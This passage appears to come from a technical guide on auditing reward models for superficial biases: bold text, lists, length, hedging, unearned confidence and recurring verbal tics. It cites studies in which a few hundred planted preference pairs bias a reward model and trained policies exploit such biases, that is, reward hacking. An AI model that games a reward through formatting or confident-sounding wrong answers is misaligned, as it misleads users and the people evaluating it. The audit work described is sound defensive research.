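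Newer reward models may penalise length, so the auditor should also test prompts that ask for a full explanation or every step of a calculation. If the top completions for these prompts are shorter than the random ones, or a short wrong answer outscores a long correct one, the reward model is biased towards short answers. Subtracting a length penalty from its scores would strengthen that bias.

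## Bullet points, bold text and other formatting

A program can strip the bullets, bold and headers from an answer in seconds, so formatting's effect on the score is easier to measure than padding's. Judging whether the formatting helps readers is harder, because a list can improve or worsen an answer depending on the question.

### What it looks like on the page

Suppose a user asks, "My orchid is in flower. Should I repot it now?" Here is an invented answer in prose:

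> It's better to wait until the flowers have dropped, because repotting disturbs the roots and the plant may then shed its buds. The exception is root rot, which will kill the plant if you leave it, so it's better to repot now even though you may lose the flowers.

And here is the same content as a list:

> **Repotting Your Orchid**
>
> - **Wait** until the flowers have dropped.
> - Repotting disturbs the **roots**.
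> - The plant may shed its **buds**.
> - Root rot will **kill** the plant if you leave it.
> - With root rot, repot **now**.
> - You may **lose** the flowers.

The list drops "because", "then" and "so", which leaves the user to work out that the second and third bullets are the reason for the first, and that the fifth is an exception to it. The header repeats a topic the user has just raised. Someone who skims the bold words reads "wait, roots, buds, kill, now, lose", which includes both possible answers to the question.

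Real answers have the same faults. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained a model on a reward model's choices and printed its reply to "Who is Larry Page?" in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The reply has bold headings for "Philanthropy" and "Current Status", each with a single bullet underneath.

Turning an answer into a list can also remove content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *Chasing the Tail*) asked what the last word at the end of the world will be, and who will say it. One answer proposed "Oops", from a scientist who realises the mistake too late. GPT-4 preferred a rival answer until this one was given bold text and a numbered list. But the numbered version, as printed, omits the sentence about the scientist, so the speaker is missing from its first item.

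### Which formats raise the score

Zhang and colleagues studied seven patterns: length, bold, lists, links, emojis, exclamation marks and affirmative openers such as "Sure, here are…". For each pattern except length, they made 200 pairs, each consisting of an answer that contained the pattern and the same answer with it removed, and had various models choose between the two. A model with no preference would choose the version with the pattern about 50% of the time.

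The table gives results for three reward models, alongside figures for the 700,000 comparisons that trained FsfairX.

| Pattern | Found in preferred training answers | Found in rejected training answers | FsfairX favours it | ArmoRM favours it | OffsetBias favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% | 98% | 77.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% | 50.5% | 84% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% | 27% | 62% |
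| Affirmative opener | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% | 34.5% | 38% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15% | 55% | 28% |

FsfairX favoured every pattern that was more common in the preferred answers and disfavoured the two that were more common in the rejected ones. As with length, a mild imbalance in the training data went with a strong preference in the reward model. Bold appeared in only about 2% of the training answers, yet removing it lowered the score in 95.5% of the test pairs. Developers can count these patterns in their own comparison data before training any model and use the counts to decide which formats to test first.

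ArmoRM, which rates several qualities separately before combining them, was close to neutral on lists but favoured bold almost every time. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX and a stronger preference for lists.

These percentages measure how often a format raises the score, not by how much. A gain of 0.01 points counts as a full win, so the bolded version could win 95% of the pairs even if bold rarely affected which of sixteen different answers scored highest.

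### From a few hundred pairs to a trained policy

Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data is enough to bias a reward model. They started from 71,600 comparisons and deleted every example that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

| Share of planted pairs | Reward model favours bold | Reward model favours lists |
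|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

Even 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. The test somewhat favours the planted data because the team made the test pairs and the planted pairs in the same way. A reward model could have learned to recognise traces left by removing the formatting, as well as the formatting itself. Accidental imbalances in real data are also less tidy than pairs that differ only in their bullets.

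The team then ran best-of-n with a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These shifts are small for so much selection, given that the reward model scored the version with bold higher in 83% of edited pairs and the version with lists higher in 80%. This is probably because each format raised nearly every answer's score a little, while differences in content changed scores much more.

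An auditor who read 50 of these top completions would probably miss the bias. If formatting varied independently between the two completions for each prompt, bold would appear only in the top completion in about 15 pairs and only in the comparison in about 10. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven 42% of the time. The bias would be this hard to see even at n = 256, and most audits would use 16 or 32. The editing test is therefore worth running on bold and lists whether or not the counts look suspicious.

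Training can spread a format much further than selection does. Zhang and colleagues took a policy that hardly ever used bold and trained it against the same reward model in three ways. Two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers, here the best and worst of several samples according to the reward model. One DPO run used 60,000 prompts in a single round, and the other used three rounds of 20,000, with new samples from the updated policy each time. The third method was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

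| | Answers with bold | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO in one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The methods that kept sampling from the changing policy increased the use of bold text five to six times as much as the single round of training did. The team's explanation is that a policy can change its format more easily than it can improve its content, so repeated training keeps raising the reward through formatting.

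The planted pairs may not account for the whole rise. Other developers had trained a public model from the same starting policy with their own reward model, and it used bold in 41.5% of its answers. In a separate experiment, the reward model without planted pairs also made a policy use more bold and lists.

The usual measures would not have shown a problem. Over the three rounds of DPO, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects for length, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. GPT-4 judges that benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six formats in the paired test.

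### The same format on different prompts

Before their automated search, Wang and colleagues used the same reward model and rewriters to test seven formatting features from earlier work. The reward model favoured only bold text on 512 prompts drawn from a broad mixture of datasets, but on 64 prompts that asked how to do an everyday task, it also strongly favoured lists.

An average over mixed prompts can hide an effect like this. Suppose how-to questions are 5% of the prompts, and a list adds 1.5 points there and subtracts 0.05 points everywhere else. The average effect is 0.05 × 1.5 − 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.03 points, which looks negligible. But a policy trained on those scores would learn to answer nearly every how-to question with a list.

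High scores for lists might be fine, because a numbered list is often the best way to set out steps. The check measured only what the reward model scored highly, so people still have to judge whether the lists suit the prompts. Grouping the prompts by type shows where lists score higher and need that judgement.

### Formatting that arrives with length

Bold and headers tend to appear in longer answers, so a policy's marker count can rise even if its formatting gets no denser. Shinoda and colleagues counted the double asterisks that mark bold in Markdown, blank lines between paragraphs, exclamation marks and characters, but not lists. Three reward models each scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the team compared the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. When the two differed in their amount of bold, the highest-scoring answer had more 65% to 67% of the time. When they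 differed in paragraph breaks, it had more 55% to 57% of the time.

The team then trained Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on these pairs and counted again. The last column is the number of asterisk pairs divided by the length.

| Reward model | Asterisk pairs per answer | Characters per answer | Asterisk pairs per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.8 | 1,323 | 11.2 |
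| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 21.2 | 1,538 | 13.8 |
| FsfairX | 18.6 | 1,612 | 11.6 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 19.8 | 1,669 | 11.8 |

Each bold phrase has a double asterisk at both ends, so 14.8 double asterisks mark about seven phrases. All three reward models led to more bold. With GRM, the density of bold rose by 23%, which suggests a preference for bold itself. With the other two, it rose by only 3% and 6%, so most of the extra bold came with the extra text. An auditor can calculate the same density for top and comparison completions.

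*RM-Bench* (2024) uses about 1,330 prompts to test whether style can outweigh correctness. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt comes with three correct and three incorrect answers, and each set of three has a concise answer, a detailed plain-text answer and a detailed Markdown answer. Scoring every correct answer against every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "Normal" ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Hard" ones.

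Shinoda and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF-ORM | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Even the largest of the three did little better than chance when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. *RM-Bench* reports the same pattern among nearly 40 reward models from 2024 or earlier, though newer ones may do better.

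"Style" here mostly means length, however, because two of the three Hard comparisons set a concise answer against a detailed one. Only the third, which compares detailed plain text with detailed Markdown, changes the formatting while keeping the level of detail the same. Correcting FsfairX's scores for length alone raised its Hard accuracy to 80.1% and lowered its Easy accuracy to 59.6%. Some of that change may still be due to formatting, if the Markdown answers were also the longest. Anyone using the benchmark to look for a formatting artefact should therefore report the third comparison separately.

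### The style of a particular model

Some preferences extend beyond any single format. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's writing. For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable an answer was under that model, compared with the median for the other nine. They correlated this measure with five reward models' scores on 4,800 answers.

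The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a correlation of −0.21 with the scores of Skywork's Llama-based reward model but 0.16 with those of the older DeBERTa model, so the two reward models can't both be tracking quality.

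These correlations are pooled, so they have the same weakness as the pooled correlations for length, and Qwen-like answers may be better than Llama-2-like ones. The simple correction that worked for length did not work for this effect. An audit that samples from one policy will show little of the effect, because all the completions share that policy's style.

### What the list does for the question

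Lambert makes the best case for formatting. Besides the before-and-after example discussed with the coding sheet, he compares three open models' answers to 16 prompts. Preference tuning again kept the facts and added headers and numbered lists, and he considers the results easier to read and use. He writes that style is "intertwined with what the information is" and points out that a retelling of a familiar story can become a bestseller.

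He is judging examples and did not test whether readers found or remembered more. People's choices give his judgement some support. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Zhang and colleagues found lists in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the rejected ones. Better models may also use more lists, which would explain part of that gap. Voters can also reward style too much. Lambert recounts that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the Arena that was tuned to give long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. It came second, while the version Meta later released ranked far down.

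One way to judge a list is to consider what the user will do with the answer. Someone who asks "How do I repot an orchid?" will follow the steps in order and need to find their place again after each one, so numbering helps. Someone choosing between four kinds of compost can scan four bullets faster than a paragraph. But the user who asked whether it was time to repot needs one recommendation and the reason for it, and the list makes both harder to find.

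When the coding sheet's questions about lists and bold text are hard to answer, the reader can rewrite the list as prose and see what becomes harder to find, or read only the bold words and check whether they give the main point. Headers are unnecessary in an answer of only three sentences.

These judgements then go beside the scores, separately for each type of question. Suppose an auditor writes list and prose versions of 40 answers to "How do I…?" questions and 40 answers to "Should I…?" questions, with these invented results:

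| | "How do I…?" | "Should I…?" |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in score from the list | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Readers who prefer the list | 31 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

The reward model adds nearly the same amount for a list on both types of question. Readers also prefer the list on the how-to questions, but on the others they prefer the prose, by a margin that would occur in about one audit in 60 if they had no preference, so the list is an artefact there. Across both types, readers preferred the list in 43 of 80 pairs, so a test that pooled them would have found no artefact.

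## Hedging and its opposite, unearned confidence

A program can remove a disclaimer as easily as a bullet point, but it can't determine whether the disclaimer was warranted, because that depends on how strong the evidence for the claim is, and the evidence lies outside the text. Hedging therefore needs human review more than the other artefacts do.

### Three kinds of wording

Suppose a user asks, "Will seven-year-old tomato seeds still grow?" Here are three invented answers.

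| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty that matches the evidence | They may grow, but tomato seeds usually last four to six years. Put ten on damp kitchen paper, and if fewer than five sprout, it might be worth buying more. |
| Empty hedging | They may grow, but results usually vary with a number of factors. It might be worth asking a gardening expert. |
| Unearned confidence | Yes. Tomato seeds keep for ten years, so sow them as normal. |

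The first answer gives a reason for the doubt and a way to settle it. No outcome could prove the second wrong, which protects the writer but doesn't help the user decide anything. The third is the easiest to act on, but a user who does may lose weeks of the growing season.

The first two answers contain the same three hedges, "may", "usually" and "might", so a program that counts hedge words gives them the same count. The third contains none, but that alone doesn't show unearned confidence, since "A British pint is 568 ml" has none either and is correct.

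*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) contains two answers that show the same problem. They respond to a user who has headaches every afternoon at work. One hedges in almost every sentence but names two possible causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. The other is warmer and hedges less, but names no cause. Anyone who penalised the answer with more hedges would be penalising the more informative one.

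Word lists are still useful for finding the sentences to read. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected 105 phrases that weaken a claim and 76 that strengthen it. They needed six rounds of coding to exceed 90% accuracy. Some phrases fell between the two groups, and people differed widely in how much they trusted answers containing them.

For each hedge, the reader finds the claim it weakens and looks up how settled that claim is. The reader also considers how reliable the policy is on that claim. If 16 sampled answers give five different dates for an event, the policy should express doubt about the date, even if the correct one is easy to look up. A policy is calibrated if the claims it presents as 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. A reader can't check that from one answer, but repeated samples give some idea of how much doubt is justified.

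### When reward models favour vagueness

An answer can avoid commitment without using hedging words. Bharadwaj and colleagues give this example: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The more specific version is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The team suggests that annotators may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false.

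To test for this preference, the team used 100 questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one. They made a specific and a vague version of each answer with the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. They collected three human judgements per pair and took the majority choice. They then compared these choices with the scores of four reward models and calculated two rates for each feature:

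skew = the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher,

miscalibration = the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's.

The two rates can differ a great deal. Suppose people and a reward model each choose the vague version in 50 of 100 pairs. Their skews are equal, but if the model chooses it in exactly the 50 pairs where people don't, the miscalibration is 100%. In the real data, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but miscalibration was 40.6%, so they often chose it in different pairs.

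Miscalibration was above 50% for vagueness and technical jargon, meaning that the reward models disagreed with people more often than a coin toss would. It was lowest for list formatting, at about 15%, and averaged 39.4% across all five features. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

All four reward models learned from the same public collection of comparisons, so their results are not independent. The team defines vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. A vague version may therefore mention more topics, and some of the preference could be for breadth.

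Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on new pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and left the preferred answer unchanged. Miscalibration for vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. Using the same method for flattery raised miscalibration from 40.6% to 44.4%, because these reward models had already favoured flattery slightly less often than people did. Developers therefore need to know which way a reward model errs before they correct it.

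### Hedges that come in with politeness

A reward model can also start to favour hedges when its developers are trying to teach it something else. As a control for an experiment on harmful advice, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Wang and colleagues searched for biases, on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer counted as preferred. The politer answers also contained 37% more hedge words, averaging 6.05 against 4.43.

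The team then scored 799 new pairs and compared the gap between the two scores in each pair with the difference in hedge count. The rank correlation was 0.07 before the fine-tuning and 0.26 after. With this many pairs, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but other differences between the answers might. The politer answers were also 29% longer, and in 41% of the pairs only the politer answer had an exclamation mark.

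The higher correlation doesn't show that each hedge now earns more points, because fine-tuning also shrank the standard deviation of the score margins from 13.3 to 2.3. Multiplying each correlation by the matching standard deviation gives a rough effect size of 0.9 points before fine-tuning (0.07 × 13.3) and 0.6 points after it (0.26 × 2.3), though this treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. On these figures, hedges account for a larger share of much smaller differences. The larger share would still matter for best-of-n, where a feature decides the winner only if its effect is large compared with the other differences between answers.

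### When reward models punish doubt

Most evidence on open admissions of doubt shows that reward models score them too low. Riggs and Brinkmann came across a small example while using sparse autoencoders. Their reward model represented a text as about 4,000 numbers at each layer, and each number could help represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a longer list of features, here about 32,000, with only a few active at a time. Because so few are active, many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a web address. Researchers can switch off one feature and see how the score changes.

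One feature responded to "I don't know". Switching it off raised the score of one preferred answer in the training data from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's score unchanged. In the hand-written test, Riggs and Brinkmann describe "I don't know" as the intended reply, but it scored −7.19, lower than both "Paris is the capital of France." and a "yo mama" joke. The feature explained only part of the gap in scores, and punctuation explained some of the rest.

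This reward model was small and weakly trained. Riggs called it "pretty bad" and blamed inconsistent training data and an old base model. On average, it scored preferred answers only 1.04 points higher than rejected ones. The example shows how such a penalty can look inside a network, but it is poor evidence about better reward models.

Zhou and colleagues measured the penalty more systematically in an OpenAssistant reward model, the same DeBERTa model used in the length tests. They asked for the capitals of various countries and scored replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, phrases that strengthened the claim averaged 0.82, and phrases that weakened it, such as "I think it's", averaged −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements predicts that more than 99% of people would pick the plain one.

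The training data contained a much milder imbalance, as it did for length and bold text. Weakening phrases appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so annotators were penalizing doubt rather than rewarding certainty.

A policy can become overconfident just by dropping "I think". In a quiz that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with phrases like "I'm certain". When an answer expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

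False confidence also did more lasting harm than false doubt. In two further groups of 25, participants saw 50 answers and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. One group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20. These participants made good decisions 76% of the time in those 20 rounds and 86% of the time in the remaining 30, even though the wording in the later rounds matched the answers' accuracy. The other group saw five hedged correct answers instead, and their good decisions rose from 66% to 98%. The groups were small and the questions were all about capital cities, but the difference is a reason to treat unearned confidence as the worse fault.

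### Overconfidence in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models still penalise doubt when the answer is wrong. Write C for a correct answer and I for an incorrect one, both stated flatly, and add U when the answer begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model that can do the task should score the four versions in this order:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

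A wrong answer stated without hedging ranks last because it gives the user no warning. The table shows how five reward models did on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column gives the drop in accuracy at picking the correct answer when that answer is hedged and the wrong one isn't, averaged over MMLU and three other question sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats flat wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats flat wrong answer | Average fall in accuracy, in points |
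|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 |

Both percentages should be high, but three of the five reward models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points, with the smallest fall in the oldest model. One exception to the general pattern was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

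On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B penalised hedging almost as often on questions it got wrong as on those it got right. It scored the flat correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly. A reward model might reasonably penalise doubt only on questions it can answer.

The test is narrow because every hedged answer used the same opening phrase. Some people would also dislike that phrase in an answer to a school maths problem, even if the answer were correct. But that doesn't justify scoring a wrong answer higher because it sounds confident.

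Fein and colleagues applied the same correction they had used for length, but removed the direction that separates hedged answers from unhedged ones. The average fall in accuracy shrank to less than 2 points for every model, and the average score on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The correction also made the models penalise needless hedging less. Among the MMLU questions that Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ranked correctly, the share where it scored the hedged version of the right answer above the unhedged one rose from 0.5% to 37.3%.

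The same bias appears when confidence is stated as a score or label. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes adding different confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently favoured the higher score, whether the benchmark marked the answer as better or worse. Fein and colleagues used "low", "medium" and "high" instead, because some reward models favoured particular points on a rating scale. They then correlated the label each model scored highest with whether the model had picked the correct answer. The highest correlation was 0.35, for Skywork-Llama-8B, and DeBERTa's was almost exactly zero. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still included confidence among the superficial features they set out to correct.

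These results are compatible with the preference for vagueness, because a claim like "Exercise supports health" commits the writer to very little without expressing open doubt. A policy could avoid both penalties by making broad claims in a confident tone. It could also add details that look like evidence, such as the unsupported "80–90% confidence" in He and colleagues' example or the invented detail that raised scores in Wang and colleagues' search. A reader who looks only for disclaimers would miss all of these.

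### Questions with and without known answers

To find out whether a reward model errs towards hedging or unearned confidence, the auditor can collect 40 questions with well-established answers and 40 that nobody can answer for certain. The auditor then writes a confident, a qualified and an evasive answer to each question.

| | "When did the Titanic sink?" | "Will it rain in Leeds on 3 May next year?" |
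|---|---|---|
| Confident | It sank in April 1912, on its first voyage. | Yes, it will rain. May is always wet there. |
| Qualified | It probably sank in April 1912, perhaps on its first voyage. | It may rain. About one May day in three is wet there. |
| Evasive | Sources can differ on dates. It may be best to ask a historian. | Weather can vary. It may be best to check a reliable source. |
| Right order | Confident, qualified, evasive | Qualified, evasive, confident |

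The calibrated answer is the confident one for the Titanic question and the qualified one for the Leeds question. The evasive answer about Leeds is nearly useless, but it ranks above the confident one because it won't lead anyone to cancel plans needlessly. Not everyone will agree with this ranking, so two readers should rank the answers without seeing the scores, and the auditor should drop any question on which they disagree. The three answers also need to be about the same length, since real qualified answers tend to be longer than confident ones.

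Some errors will come from missing knowledge. For the questions with known answers, the auditor can first check that the reward model scores the correct answer above a plausible wrong one when neither is hedged. If it doesn't, its scores on that question are little evidence about how it treats hedging. The auditor can also add a hedged version of the wrong answer, which gives the four-way comparison that Fein and colleagues used.

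Three answers can come in six orders, so random scores would produce the right one about a sixth of the time. Comparing the answers two at a time is more informative. Suppose the results are these:

| | Known answer | No known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident scores above qualified | 39 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Average lead of confident over qualified | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Qualified scores above evasive | 35 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
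| Evasive scores above confident | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The first row should be close to 40 on the left and close to 0 on the right. This reward model gets the questions with known answers almost entirely right, but it scores the confident guess higher on 31 of the other 40. A reward model with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven in fewer than one in 1,000 audits. The confident answer's lead is only 0.4 points smaller when nothing supports that answer.

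As with lists, pooling the two groups would hide the fault, because the reward model ranks the confident and qualified answers correctly for 48 of the 80 questions.

The evasive answers seldom win, so this reward model doesn't favour empty hedging. Another reward model might score evasive answers above confident ones on settled medical questions but not on settled history questions, so splitting these results by topic is useful too.

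The hand-written answers show which of the three kinds the reward model would favour if the policy wrote them all. To see what the policy actually writes, the auditor samples 16 completions for each of the 40 questions without known answers. Suppose 22 of 40 randomly chosen completions admit that nobody knows, but only 9 of the 40 top-scoring completions do. Training on these scores would then teach the policy to guess. If almost none of the samples admit it, even a better reward model would have few such answers to reinforce, so the developers first need to teach the policy to express doubt.

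## What the reading can miss

Readers can't find a feature that none of the sampled completions have. Wang and colleagues' trials give some idea of this limit. They planted biases in a reward model and measured how often a language model reading the scored answers suggested the planted feature.

### Features that are too rare or too common

The team used three features that a program can detect: a filler opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the score of every answer with the feature, plus random noise to stand in for everything else that affects a real score. They used the same reward model as the judge, but with a penalty in place of the bonus, so by design the two scored the feature in opposite directions.

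The language model still suggested the filler opening even when the bonus was small relative to the noise. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was also naming features that didn't separate high-scoring completions from low-scoring ones. That makes the result less impressive than it sounds, because a reader who lists every conspicuous habit will include the planted one whether or not it is associated with higher scores.

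The language model did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal. The size of this effect is uncertain because each point had only ten trials, and 7 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably missed no obvious, widespread bias, but they don't claim that it found every bias.

No one ran these trials with human readers, but people work from the same kind of sample. Suppose a policy opens 95% of its answers with "Sure", and the reward model scores that opening so highly that every top completion has it. Only two or three of 50 comparison completions will lack it, and chance alone would produce a 3 to 0 split a quarter of the time. Missing this bias does limited damage, because training can only raise the rate from 95% to 100%. However, training won't remove the habit.

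The reading can miss rare features that training could later reinforce. If a feature occurs in one answer in 10,000, an audit that samples 16 answers for each of 50 prompts has only an 8% chance of including it. A training run that samples 800,000 answers will include it about 80 times, and training could reinforce it each time.

### Text the starting policy never writes

Training also changes what the policy writes, so it can produce text that no sample from the starting policy would contain. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Paid labellers then compared the results with summaries that people had written. Light training improved the summaries. Heavier training made them worse while the reward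 model predicted that they were getting better, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from its starting point had reached about 250. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls", and six describe someone as acting "stubbornly". The summaries still give the rough gist of each post, as the researchers note.

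Any reader would object to these summaries, but the starting policy would almost never have written one. Picking the best of 16 samples produces a divergence of at most 1.8 nats from that policy. If the divergence of 250 is also in nats, best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to reach it. That divergence is extreme, and the team trained this policy to show what happens without enough restraint, so the example isn't evidence of how often ordinary training ends this way.

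The same work also describes a bias that people could find without training a policy. Labellers made small edits to improve some summaries, and the team tested whether its later reward models preferred the edited versions. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. An editing test can therefore expose a preference for length, but it only covers biases that people think to test for, and no one would think of "pls".

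### Biases that training never exploits

An audit can also find a bias that a policy may never learn, such as the preference for triple spaces. Wang and colleagues still think it is worth looking for a wide range of biases, because it is hard to predict which ones will emerge in training, or when.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a policy may or may not learn to exploit a bias in its reward. Its experiments planted four kinds of bias (towards certain words, a format, a tone, and self-praise) on each of two datasets, one bias per run. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. Typically, the biased reward kept climbing after some point in training, while a reward without the bias levelled off or fell. The policy exploited the biases towards certain words and self-praise on both datasets, so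 the two exceptions involved format or tone.

The suggested explanation for the exceptions is that the behaviour was rare on those prompts, so the policy might have needed many more training steps to discover it. This hypothesis fits the wide variation in when the other six runs began to go wrong. A bias that has no effect in a short run could still emerge in a longer one. Before training, the best guide is probably the earlier calculation that multiplies a feature's frequency by its gain in score.

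### A habit that looks harmless in any one answer

The goblins in OpenAI's models were also hard to catch because a single mention did no harm. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the numbers didn't seem alarming at the time.

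Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which tells the model to be playful. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

The playful instructions could explain some of that difference. To check whether training had contributed, staff used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and the comparison shows only a correlation, since outputs with creatures may also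 have been more playful in other ways.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI suggests that the tic can then spread further through a feedback loop, in which rewarded answers contain the tic, developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model produces it more readily.

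GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of both. Staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, but its fixes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, so staff added an instruction in Codex to avoid mentioning the creatures.

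### Whether reading would have caught the goblins

OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone reading the reward's highest-scoring outputs before training. An audit that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem, because the reward didn't apply to those prompts. Developers who use a separate reward for one system prompt therefore need to sample completions under that prompt too.

Even with the right prompt, finding the creatures would have depended on how strongly the reward favoured them. Suppose 1% of Nerdy answers mentioned one. If those answers always won, about 15% of the best-of-16 completions would mention a creature, and someone reading 50 of them would see seven or eight. If the reward only doubled the rate, the reader would probably see one. They might well have considered it harmless or even charming, as OpenAI concedes a single "little goblin" could be.

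Paired tests could have failed too. Readers who compared the same answer with and without a goblin might have preferred the goblin. In that case J(A) would have been above 0.5, and the test would have found no bias. The joke becomes annoying only when it appears in answer after answer, and judging one pair at a time doesn't measure that.

Counting words can reveal what reading misses. A program can compare how often each word appears in the top completions with how often it appears in all the samples. With 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs in 1% of all samples should appear in about ten of the top completions. If it appears in 20, the reward may favour it, but among 10,000 equally rare words, about 35 would reach 20 by chance. With 10,000 prompts, the same doubling would mean 200 appearances instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

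Sampling and scoring that many answers takes more compute than a small audit, but people need to read only the examples that contain the flagged words. They need to check these because some of the words will be there for good reasons, as most mentions of frogs were.

### Wrong answers that convince readers

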